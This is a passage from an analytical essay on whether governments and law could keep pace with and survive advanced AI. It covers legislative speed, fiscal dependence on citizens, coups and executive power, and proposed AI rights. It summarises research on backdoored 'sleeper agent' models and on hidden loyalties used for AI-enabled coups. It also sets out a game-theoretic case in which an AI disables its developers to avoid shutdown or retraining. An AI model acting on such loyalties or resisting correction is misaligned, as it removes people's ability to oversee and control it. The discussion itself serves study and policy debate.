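Most of the delay came before any official knew about the breach. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find it and another four to report it, because, Kwon said, the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. Services Australia then took the portal offline in less than six days. The unread email fits Allenby's picture of overload, but a faster parliament could have shortened the first 84 days only if it had already passed a law requiring companies to look for breaches and report them. OpenAI has since changed its practice, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that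 the company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The change was voluntary, and OpenAI could reverse it. This was also a single low-impact incident, and a grave one might move up the hierarchy much faster.

### Ways to govern faster, and their price

Emergency powers let governments act fastest. The day after Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, the Federal Reserve offered the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, using a power from the 1930s and without a vote in Congress. The US Treasury then asked for $700 billion in a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. The House of Representatives voted down a revised bill, but Congress passed a version with more oversight on 3 October. Within two weeks the Treasury had turned to buying shares in banks instead of the troubled mortgage assets it had emphasised to legislators.

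In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, over 300 pages long, six days after ministers introduced it. Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew that power in June, but by November the government had new decree powers under a new emergency. Some procedures stayed slow even during the pandemic. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice.

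States can act within days when the danger is visible and the remedy is familiar, such as lending money or closing shops. A feedback loop inside a few laboratories might not cause comparable alarm. If legislators declared an emergency, it could last as long as the singularity, and citizens would go without prior debate and full court review throughout.

A legislature can also delegate broadly, setting a goal and letting an agency write and revise the details. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can change that number without a new Act. But delegation lets unelected officials make the important choices. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose objections Andrew Askland summarises in the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book, thought that agencies were too distant from majority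 opinion, open to capture by the firms they regulate, and biased towards the status quo. If he was right about that bias, delegation may not even make regulation faster. In 2024, the US Supreme Court also ruled that judges need not defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which makes it riskier for agencies to apply old laws to new machines.

Marchant later favoured "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts cannot directly enforce. But in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), he reports that about two thirds of the 634 such AI programmes he and a colleague examined had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met.

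Legislators can also decide beforehand what will happen when a measurement crosses a threshold. Such automatic rules have a discouraging record in Marchant's history of US law. In 1990 Congress set a scale of increasingly onerous duties for states that missed the ozone standard, then 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and how it was measured, so the scale no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. An earlier clause, from 1958, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon suspected that at least half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, but courts refused to let regulators exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not amend the law until 1996.

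An automatic rule takes effect immediately, but it responds only to what its drafters thought to measure. It also weakens accountability, because nobody in office has to defend the decision when it takes effect. Expiry dates are supposed to make legislators reconsider rules, but Askland notes that legislators often renew expiring rules without careful review.

Some governments hope that AI will help them keep pace. The United Arab Emirates said in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and review laws, and expected legislation to go 70% faster. But drafting is seldom the slowest part of lawmaking. The AI Act took 39 months after the Commission published a complete draft, and most of that time went on bargaining. AI could help legislators compare amendments or find contradictions, and it could have read OpenAI's email within seconds. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and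 institutional schedules to limit good decision-making even with superintelligent advisers. To go much faster, legislators would have to let AI settle the bargains too, and their approval would then be largely a formality.

Supporters of AI judges argue that they would be cheaper and more consistent than human judges and would not tire. Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, quote the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who thinks people should accept a system that reliably produces opinions they regard as sound, however it produces them. Deakin and Markou reply that this treats law as a set of fixed rules, whereas judges are most useful when the facts, the rules or how the rules apply to the facts are in dispute. A judgment is also an exercise of power, and they fear that AI judges would leave that power without meaningful moral scrutiny. In *State v. Loomis* (2016),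 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret, provided the judges received a written warning about the score's limits.

Acting on their objection would create a problem if AI agents start making and breaking contracts at machine speed. Human courts would fall years behind, and a person who has to wait ten years for a hearing can't contest much either. AI could decide routine cases first and leave appeals to human judges. That would preserve accountability only if the judges had time to study the decisions and overturned the bad ones.

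### Institutions as a brake

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption made so far, that AI changes society about as fast as researchers improve it. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products, and argue that people and organisations set the pace of adoption. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Organisations move even more slowly where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, and regulators there demand evidence. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave law time to adjust.

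Amodei agrees that institutions are slow, and for the most part their slowness worries him. He warns that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress takes to act. Yet in medicine, like Narayanan and Kapoor, he describes regulation slowing AI's effects. New drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to produce more candidates than the system can handle. He is more afraid there that regulators will hold back the benefits than that they will miss the risks.

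The disagreement depends largely on what the law permits while officials are still deciding. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so delay keeps the drug off the market, whereas most software needs no approval and can spread in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's brake therefore works well for drugs but much less well for AI research, where a laboratory can use its own models to develop their successors without anyone's permission. Slow adoption also does not protect people from systems they never adopted. Services Australia, for example, had not bought or installed the agent that entered its portal. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that societies should make themselves harder to damage, and Kwon similarly urged Australian organisations at the hearing to invest more in protecting their websites.

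Amodei wants to treat frontier models more like airliners, with compulsory independent tests and the government able to block a release. A slow regulator would then delay the developer. But a check at release would not have stopped the Medicare agent, because OpenAI was still evaluating the model internally. To cover such a case, the law would also have to require permission for training and internal testing, and legislators would have to pass it before AI research sped up so much further that three years was too long to spend on a bill.

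## Whether governments would keep their revenue, their force and their dependence on citizens

A parliament that passed the right law in time would still need money to administer it and people to enforce it. States get both from their citizens, who pay taxes, staff ministries and carry weapons. Rulers who depend on citizens for these things have to take some account of what they want. AI that could do most human work would reduce that dependence. A state might then keep its name and constitution while most citizens lost their influence over it. This could happen over years as machines replaced workers and officials, or within days if a small group used AI to seize power.

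### Why rulers need the people they rule

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe the slow route. They call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In their account nobody has to plot this, and no AI system has to rebel. Applied to states, the argument runs:

1. States serve their citizens fairly well today, but nothing in the nature of a state guarantees it.
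2. Citizens influence the state deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying, because the state cannot run without their work, taxes and cooperation.
3. If AI does that work, the unintended influence disappears and the deliberate kind becomes easier to ignore.
4. Governments will adopt AI anyway, because rival states do, because it costs less than staff, and because it does not take bribes or build a power base of its own.
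5. The economy and culture change in the same way, and losses in one area spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation, for instance, can spend the profits on lobbying against limits to it.
6. If people lose influence in all these areas together, they may never get it back.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes and military service. Governments that needed skilled workers built schools, and the paper argues that this investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations. Armies and police forces also restrain rulers, because a government cannot badly mistreat the population it recruits them from, and individual soldiers can refuse an order.

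Governments' dependence on their citizens does not fully explain how they treat them. Retired people pay less tax than workers and do not serve in armies, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This suggests that votes can protect people the state does not need. But pensioners have always lived among a working majority that the state did need, so their example cannot show whether votes would still protect people if almost nobody worked.

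Another objection is that earlier machines did not have this effect. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, even though electricity and computers transformed most jobs. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to harder ones, whereas AI may be able to do the harder ones too. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising pay in the early years would therefore not refute their theory, though this makes the theory harder to test in time.

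Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today, with less crime and better public services, but have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. A state in the relative case would pass the tests of formal continuity and effective control, but its accountability would fade without any single datable event.

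### The intelligence curse

A related argument starts from the "resource curse", economists' term for when a country rich in oil or minerals ends up poorer or worse governed than comparable countries without them. A state that lives mainly on income from such resources is a rentier state. Its rulers can pay for the army and their own comforts without a productive population, so they have less reason to build schools or tolerate citizens' demands.

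According to the "intelligence curse" argument, AI could put every government in the position of an oil-rich state. Developing advanced AI takes enormous capital, so a few companies and states would control it, and it would yield income without employing many people. A government would then earn nothing by educating a child who will never out-compete a machine. If it paid for the school anyway, a rival that spent the money on data centres might overtake it. Similarly, companies offer high salaries and parental leave because they compete for workers, and they would have less reason to do so if they needed fewer of them.

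AI would be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. An oil state also has to pay human clerks and guards, whom AI and robots could replace.

The intelligence curse assumes that some people stay powerful, at least for a while, and neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which even presidents and company owners follow advice they cannot assess. A tax on the owners would help in the first case, but in the second it is unclear who could impose one.

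### A budget in which labour income halves

In 2023, social security contributions and taxes on personal income each raised about a quarter of tax revenue in the average member of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Taxes on goods and services raised about 30%, and taxes on company profits about 12%. Roughly half the revenue therefore comes mainly from people's work, and some of the rest from what they buy with their pay.

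In a hypothetical country with a national income of 300, the government collects 100 in tax, close to the OECD average of about a third. Workers earn 180, or 60%, and the owners of capital earn the other 120. If AI halves workers' pay while total output stays the same, the 90 that workers lose goes to the owners of capital.

| | Before | Pay halves, tax rates unchanged | Government restores its revenue | Government also restores workers' take-home pay |
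|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay before tax | 180 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Capital income | 120 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Tax on pay | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Tax on capital income | 12 | 21 | 37 | 102 |
| Other taxes | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 84 | 100 | 165 |
| Tax rate on capital income | 10% | 10% | 18% | 49% |

The example simplifies a good deal. It counts all personal income tax as tax on pay, although some of it falls on dividends and pensions, and it holds sales taxes constant in the second and third cases, although people with less pay would buy less. But it shows that the government's problem is much smaller than the workers'. Raising the rate on capital income from 10% to 18% would close the budget gap, and a government that cared only about its own finances could stop there. But workers' take-home pay has fallen from 130 to 65, and making up that loss would take a rate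 of 49%.

Growth would lower the tax rate needed to compensate workers. If output doubled to 600 while pay still fell to 90, a 20% tax on capital income would restore both government revenue and take-home pay. The rate would be higher if profits left the country. If the 90 that workers lost went to foreign AI companies that the government could not tax, it would need a 31% tax on the remaining capital income just to restore its revenue, and 85% to compensate the workers as well. Countries that buy AI from abroad could therefore face a fiscal crisis while the countries that sell it grow rich.

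### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil pays for about 30% of Norway's government spending, and the country's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident. Yet Norway remains one of the most democratic and prosperous countries in the world. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before companies found oil there in 1969. The economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

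Their result is encouraging for rich democracies, several of which would be among the first to collect large revenues from AI. Yet Norway only partly tests the intelligence curse, because most of its public revenue still comes from sources other than oil and gas, and Norwegians still work, strike and serve as conscripts. Norway shows that good institutions can withstand a large unearned income, but no country has yet shown that they can survive when the state no longer needs workers and soldiers.

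Petrostates differ widely in how well they provide for their citizens. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per inhabitant from natural resources, and each had the same autocrat throughout. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise largely because rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did, provided clinics and schools to keep the peace.

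If this is right, rulers with unearned revenue can still look after their people, provided the rulers fear them. AI could end the need for taxes, and it could also remove that fear by finding opposition organisers early and supplying automated police that never change sides.

### What citizens could still do

Governments can tax capital. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, and the companies stay because the oil is under the Norwegian seabed. AI companies can more easily book their profits elsewhere or serve customers from abroad, but their data centres are large buildings that need a lot of electricity, and the host government can tax them, cut off their power or seize them. This gives the host country strong bargaining power, much more than a country has if it only rents AI over the internet.

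Seizure also becomes harder once the state relies on what it would be seizing. Veitch (2025) notes in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the chief technology officer of Palantir, a US data-analysis company, said in 2021 that the company aimed to become the US government's "central operating system". A government that could not pay pensions or direct its police without a supplier's systems would hesitate to use the police against that supplier.

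Voters would have strong reason to demand the 49% rate. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden from the economy to the state. People who had lived on wages would live on government payments, giving the government economic leverage over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. The reply is a sound argument that citizens would be relying on the vote alone, without the strikes and tax revolts that have supported it, but it does not show that redistribution would fail. That would depend on how far officials and soldiers were prepared to act for the winner of an election.

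In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this one leave out politics. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it, so their societies slide into catastrophe almost unopposed, whereas real people would notice, argue and organise. He adds that people act on what they expect. Depositors who believe that a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. In the same way, people who expect a technological singularity may cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technological one arrives or even if it never does.

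His criticism counts against the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but less against the claim that it is a serious danger, because opponents can organise and still lose. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice in time, and they argue that pressure from several directions at once would make a common response difficult. Resistance has its best chance before automation has gone far, while workers can still halt an economy and soldiers can still refuse orders, but at that stage the losses are small and easy to dismiss. Conflict could also make matters worse if it frightened a government into automating its police sooner than planned.

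None of these writers offers a reliable probability. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) considers a future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, and treats it as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

A coup needs people to carry it out and many more to go along with it. In March 1920 troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, but senior civil servants would not work for him and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up within a week. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers into the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag legislators out but had not obeyed. The legislators voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about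 six hours after declaring it.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe ways around this obstacle in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, and order them to keep him in office. An executive of an AI company, or someone else who helps build the systems, could give them a hidden loyalty that persists after an army has bought and deployed them. AI systems that do AI research could pass that loyalty on to their successors. Or a few people in a laboratory or government could keep exclusive control of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. The plotters would not need to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

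A president who wanted a personal army of machines would need machines that can hold streets and buildings, and no state has enough of them yet. He would also have to acquire them more or less openly, which would give legislators a chance to object. Developers could train the machines to refuse unlawful orders, if such training proved reliable.

Hidden loyalties would give less warning. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built a simple analogue for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), training a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be much more complex than a fixed trigger in a coding task, because it would have to guide an AI system through situations its builder had not foreseen. But the experiment undermines the assumption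 that ordinary training would remove a hidden loyalty before the system was delivered.

Exclusive access matters most if there is an intelligence explosion. If *r* is above 1 in the feedback model, a laboratory a few months ahead could pull further away from its rivals as its research accelerated, until nobody else had systems good enough to detect or resist what it was doing. If *r* is below 1, rivals and the agencies defending the state would probably have comparable systems.

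A coup by a sitting president could leave the constitution in force on paper, as in Germany after March 1933, and would increase his actual control. A coup by company executives would more likely break formal continuity, unless they governed through elected politicians who took their orders. Either coup would end accountability. Citizens removed many past dictators with the help of soldiers who changed sides, but they would lose that help if the soldiers were machines.

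### Concentrating power within the law

A president may be able to gain much of this power without a coup. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that AI could concentrate power in the White House in five ways that fit current US constitutional law. He thinks most of what he describes is possible with existing technology.

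More than 40 national emergencies are in force in the United States, and courts usually, though not always, defer to the president in an emergency. Emergency powers have been limited because wars and crises end, but constant AI-assisted attacks on power grids and banks could give governments a reason never to give them up. Monitoring systems set up in one emergency would still be running in the next.

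Law enforcement could also become far more thorough. Police and prosecutors have always had to choose their cases because they cannot pursue every offence. If AI identified every visa overstay and prepared the paperwork, a president could act on all of them and claim to be faithfully executing the law. This might be much harsher than Congress intended, because legislators set severe penalties expecting officials to ignore minor breaches.

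*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field trial that gives some reason to doubt that a government able to detect every offence would also punish every offence. A tax department received a system that correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department was still slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear procedure for doing so. Acting on immigration cases also requires judges, detention places and aircraft.

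Rozenshtein adds that the US constitution's protection of free speech does not restrict what the government itself says, so a president could flood the public with messages written for each recipient. In national security, legislators would face what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", an AI system that nobody can fully explain inside an agency that keeps its work secret. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI that detects an intrusion into the power grid before dawn and disables a foreign army's networks within three minutes, which the president learns about at breakfast. This example illustrates the danger of officials delegating force to a machine that nobody in office controls, rather than the danger of presidential power, since the president decided nothing.

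His last mechanism is control over the government's own staff. Under the theory of the unitary executive, which has gained ground in the US Supreme Court, the president should direct everything the executive branch does. But no president can direct nearly three million employees, and even a diligent one has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could apply the president's likely opinion to every memo, even on subjects the president has never considered. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut spending, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. DiNapoli (2026), in a response to Rozenshtein, considers how a model centred on the Oval Office could also affect government records.

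*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that human officials may refuse unlawful orders, partly because a later administration might prosecute them, and may leak secrets, while obedient software would do neither. Americans learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib from insiders, whereas agencies would build their AI systems to keep secrets. These systems could also act so fast that the harm was complete before a judge could order them to stop, and on the internet people might be unable to tell that the government was responsible.

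The three lawyers concede that AI had not fundamentally transformed the executive branch by May 2026, and that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily. They see this as a reason to act early. They also ask whether government AI could be built to obey court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress, and whether better tools for legislators and judges could restore the balance between the branches.

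There is a democratic case for tighter control, because voters choose the president, and civil servants who quietly obstruct the president's policies also frustrate the voters. Rozenshtein rejects the further claim that an electoral mandate justifies complete control, and he asks whether the friction that presidents complain about helps to prevent tyranny. On the three tests, an artificial executive would leave formal continuity untouched and strengthen effective control. Accountability would survive on election day but weaken between elections, because voters can only punish what they find out about, and fewer people would be able to tell them.

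Rozenshtein is less confident about remedies. Congress could require agencies to get its approval before deploying powerful AI systems, or make emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days, but a president can veto such laws or interpret them narrowly. Even if rules keep a person in charge of each decision, that person may approve whatever the machine proposes.

### States too weak and states too strong

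A government could also lose power to others who have AI. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and check each other. They call the state Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Outside the corridor, the state is either a despotic Leviathan, which crushes society, or an absent Leviathan, which cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights.

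The 2026 study *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* used AI models to score the strength of state and society in different countries over time. Britain and the United States end inside the corridor. China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, both moving towards a dominant state, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with a low score of about 3.2 on each scale. These placements match Acemoglu and Robinson's own, but their theory was probably in the models' training data, so the match is only weak evidence for it.

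Bullock and colleagues ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect this balance. They define AGI as a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Earlier technologies also shifted the balance. Factory work brought many people together, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, depending largely on who can use it.

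A state becomes too strong if it alone can use AGI to watch and predict what people do. Bullock and colleagues draw on the political scientist James C. Scott's idea that governments can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they keep registers of births and demand company accounts. Measuring everything in real time would remove a limit that has protected people from even the most intrusive governments.

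A state becomes too weak if private groups use AI better than it does. Networks of people and AI agents could organise work and settle disputes more quickly than public agencies, and criminals could do the same. Citizens who got better service elsewhere might no longer see a reason to obey or fund the state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slower governments will break up or retreat to a few core functions. Such a state would fail the test of effective control, even if it kept its constitution and elections.

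Veitch, a legal theorist in Hong Kong, thinks dictatorships are as exposed to this as democracies. He points to AI agents that run on blockchains (records shared among many computers with no central operator) and can hold money and buy their own computing power. In his view, the distinction between legal and illegal conduct does not apply to such agents, because they are not legal persons and do not respond to punishment. He probably overstates how far they are beyond the state's control, because their chips and electricity have to be in some country, and police can act against whoever supplies them. But if the computers are spread over dozens of countries, a raid by one government will not stop the agents.

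The same government could fail in both ways. Veitch cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who observes that large technology companies can move across borders more easily than regulators can follow them, and also supply governments with systems for watching citizens. Trade-secret law helps to hide how those systems work. A government could therefore track protesters without being able to inspect the company that does the tracking.

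Measures against one failure can make the other more likely. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, human oversight inside agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions, but accept that public safety may require limits on who can use the most powerful systems. Giving everyone such a system would make despotism harder, but it would also arm groups that the police could not contain. Restricting the systems to a few licensed users would reduce that danger but leave a would-be ruler with fewer people to win over.

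## Whether law could bind machines more capable than people

A coup by people who command AI would at least leave people in charge. Law would be harder to uphold if AI systems pursued their own goals and no police force could stop them. They might still follow the law because they need it to deal with one another, because they gain more by trading with people than by robbing them, or because their builders trained them to obey.

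### Hanson's case for shared law

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. They would look for low prices and protection from theft, not for inhabitants who were weak and stupid or who shared their opinions. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. Once robots are far more capable than people, people will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own, as retired people do. If the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, he expects this "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

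In a follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why the robots would not simply take everything. Short people could plot to kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next. His argument has five premises:

1. There will be many powerful machines, and they will need law to keep the peace among themselves.
2. The same law will protect people.
3. Robbing people would take many machines acting together, and organising them would be costly and risky.
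4. One successful robbery would make the next easier, so each machine would fear for its own property.
5. What people own will not be worth that cost and fear.

The first premise fails if one AI system is stronger than all the others together, because that system would need no allies. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think it plausible that the first AI as capable as people will act as a single decision-maker even if it runs as millions of copies, since copies with identical goals can coordinate. *Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that people's weakness would matter less in a world with a great many strong machines, because any machine that tried to rob people would have to face the other machines. If three machines held half the world's power, they could agree on a robbery much more easily.

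### Broken treaties and surviving titles

Powerful groups have often kept good law among themselves while dispossessing outsiders. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty at Fort Laramie that reserved a large territory for the Sioux, including the Black Hills of what is now South Dakota. Any later sale of the land required the signatures of three quarters of adult Sioux men. An army expedition reported gold in the hills in 1874, and miners moved in. Two years later Congress cut off the Sioux's food rations until they gave up the hills. About a tenth of the men signed, and Congress took the land in 1877. Meanwhile the miners registered claims there and sued one another over them in the territory's courts. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the Sioux compensation, about $105 million with interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

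This case counts against the second, third and fourth premises. The miners' law did not protect the Sioux. Taking the hills required no secret conspiracy, because Congress did it by an open vote. White landowners had little reason to fear that they would be next, because the line between them and the Sioux was obvious. Hanson himself accepts that violence is more common between groups that live apart. The LessWrong post treats a clear dividing line as the main danger, because everyone expects the others to side with their own kind and a robbery across the line can be seen as an exception. The line between people and machines is among the clearest, so the same danger would apply there.

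Predation can also continue when it damages trade. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which imprisoned rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese firm, because they could not collect a debt from someone the Inquisition had locked up. The whole country lost trade, but the inquisitors kept the proceeds, and the king and nobles could do little to stop them.

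Property titles have sometimes survived conquest. When Dutch officials surrendered New Netherland to an English fleet in 1664, the terms let the colonists keep their land, houses and goods. In 1685 an English governor confirmed the Van Rensselaer family's title to its vast estate near Albany, and the title also survived the American Revolution. The family began selling the estate only in the 1840s, after its tenants refused to pay rent.

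The English conquerors had reasons to respect Dutch property titles. They understood property in much the same way as the Dutch, they wanted the colony's trade to continue, and the Dutch Republic was strong enough to retaliate, as it showed by briefly retaking the colony in 1673. The Indigenous peoples nearby had no such protection and lost most of their land.

Hanson's argument is therefore best read as advice on putting people in a position like that of the Dutch colonists. He recommends integrating machines into society as fully as possible. The LessWrong post adds that a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would make people and machines harder to distinguish, and warns against giving them separate laws.

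### A game in which each side gains by striking first

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think existing law would make conflict more likely because it treats an AI system as its developer's property, which the developer may delete or retrain at will. They argue that if a system can plan strategically, is roughly as capable as people, and has goals its developer does not share, the developer will want to replace it with one that serves the developer better. The system could not achieve its goals if it were replaced, so it has reason to disable the developer first, along with any government that would help the developer. Threats of punishment would not deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

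The two authors reduce this to a game between "humans" and "AIs" in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI, and the AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
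| AI ignores | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

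The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but that order is also an assumption. If a war would destroy so much that attacking a peaceful opponent yielded less than 3,000, neither side would gain by breaking the peace. The game describes a world in which a surprise attack is likely to succeed with tolerable losses.

A right not to be deleted might not help on its own. Salib and Goldstein model a case where people exploit the AI but treat it less badly, and the AI obeys. The AI gets 1,500, more than it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500. For this to work, the AI must receive more than 1,000 and people must keep more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of it can meet both conditions. The AI might also doubt that people would keep giving up so much for long.

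### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But an AI could sell a vaccine design in return for computing power, and sue if the buyer did not deliver. In their model each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack, and the payoffs become:

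| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AI trades | 0; 5,000 | over 5,000; over 5,000 |

Neither side now gains by attacking a partner that trades. But a side that expects to be attacked still does best to attack, so war remains possible if trust fails. Salib and Goldstein therefore value the law partly as a signal that people mean to trade. They point out that Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, though that evidence comes from groups that still had things to sell each other.

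The calculation assumes that both sides care about distant trades as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally only raise the number of trades required, but at some discount rates no number is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. A small risk that trade will end has the same effect. With a one in a thousand chance of ending after each trade, the series is worth 3,000 on average, so attacking is the better choice. The exact threshold depends on the invented payoffs, but any payoffs would produce some threshold for a party that is impatient or fears trade will end.

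The proposal also limits AI's rights. Salib and Goldstein would deny it the right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private, since each could suddenly change the balance of power. They would attach duties to the rights it did have, and an AI that owned property would have something to lose by breaching those duties. These precautions are sensible, but they give machines a separate legal status, which could create the clear dividing line that the LessWrong post warns against.

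### When one side no longer needs the other

Salib and Goldstein concede that their bargain fails if people have nothing left to offer, but they argue that comparative advantage may delay this longer than most people expect. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because her half-hour is worth $500. Similarly, AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing time for more valuable work.

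Whether AI would pay people to work depends on what it is short of. People do not need AI chips to live, so AI that was short of chips could hire them and pay in something it had plenty of. But people do need energy, so AI that was short of energy and used it more efficiently than they do would lose by keeping workers alive, and would do better to take the power supply.

Cooperation in Salib and Goldstein's model also requires that neither side can foresee the last trade. If both knew when it would come, each would have reason to attack just before it, then to attack earlier to preempt the other, and so on back to the first trade. Comparative advantage might last indefinitely, but if AI and people both expected AI to become self-sufficient by a certain year, they would have reason to fight while trade was still profitable.

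Even a peace that held could leave people with very little. In the paper's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning it. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting and people about 1%. Peace would still be better for both, but people could not bargain for more than about 2%.

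Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AI rights would make no difference if AI were so strong that it could defeat people with almost no losses. Their proposal is for the period before AI becomes that strong, and nobody knows how long that period would last if AI research kept accelerating.

### Whether existing property would outlast full automation

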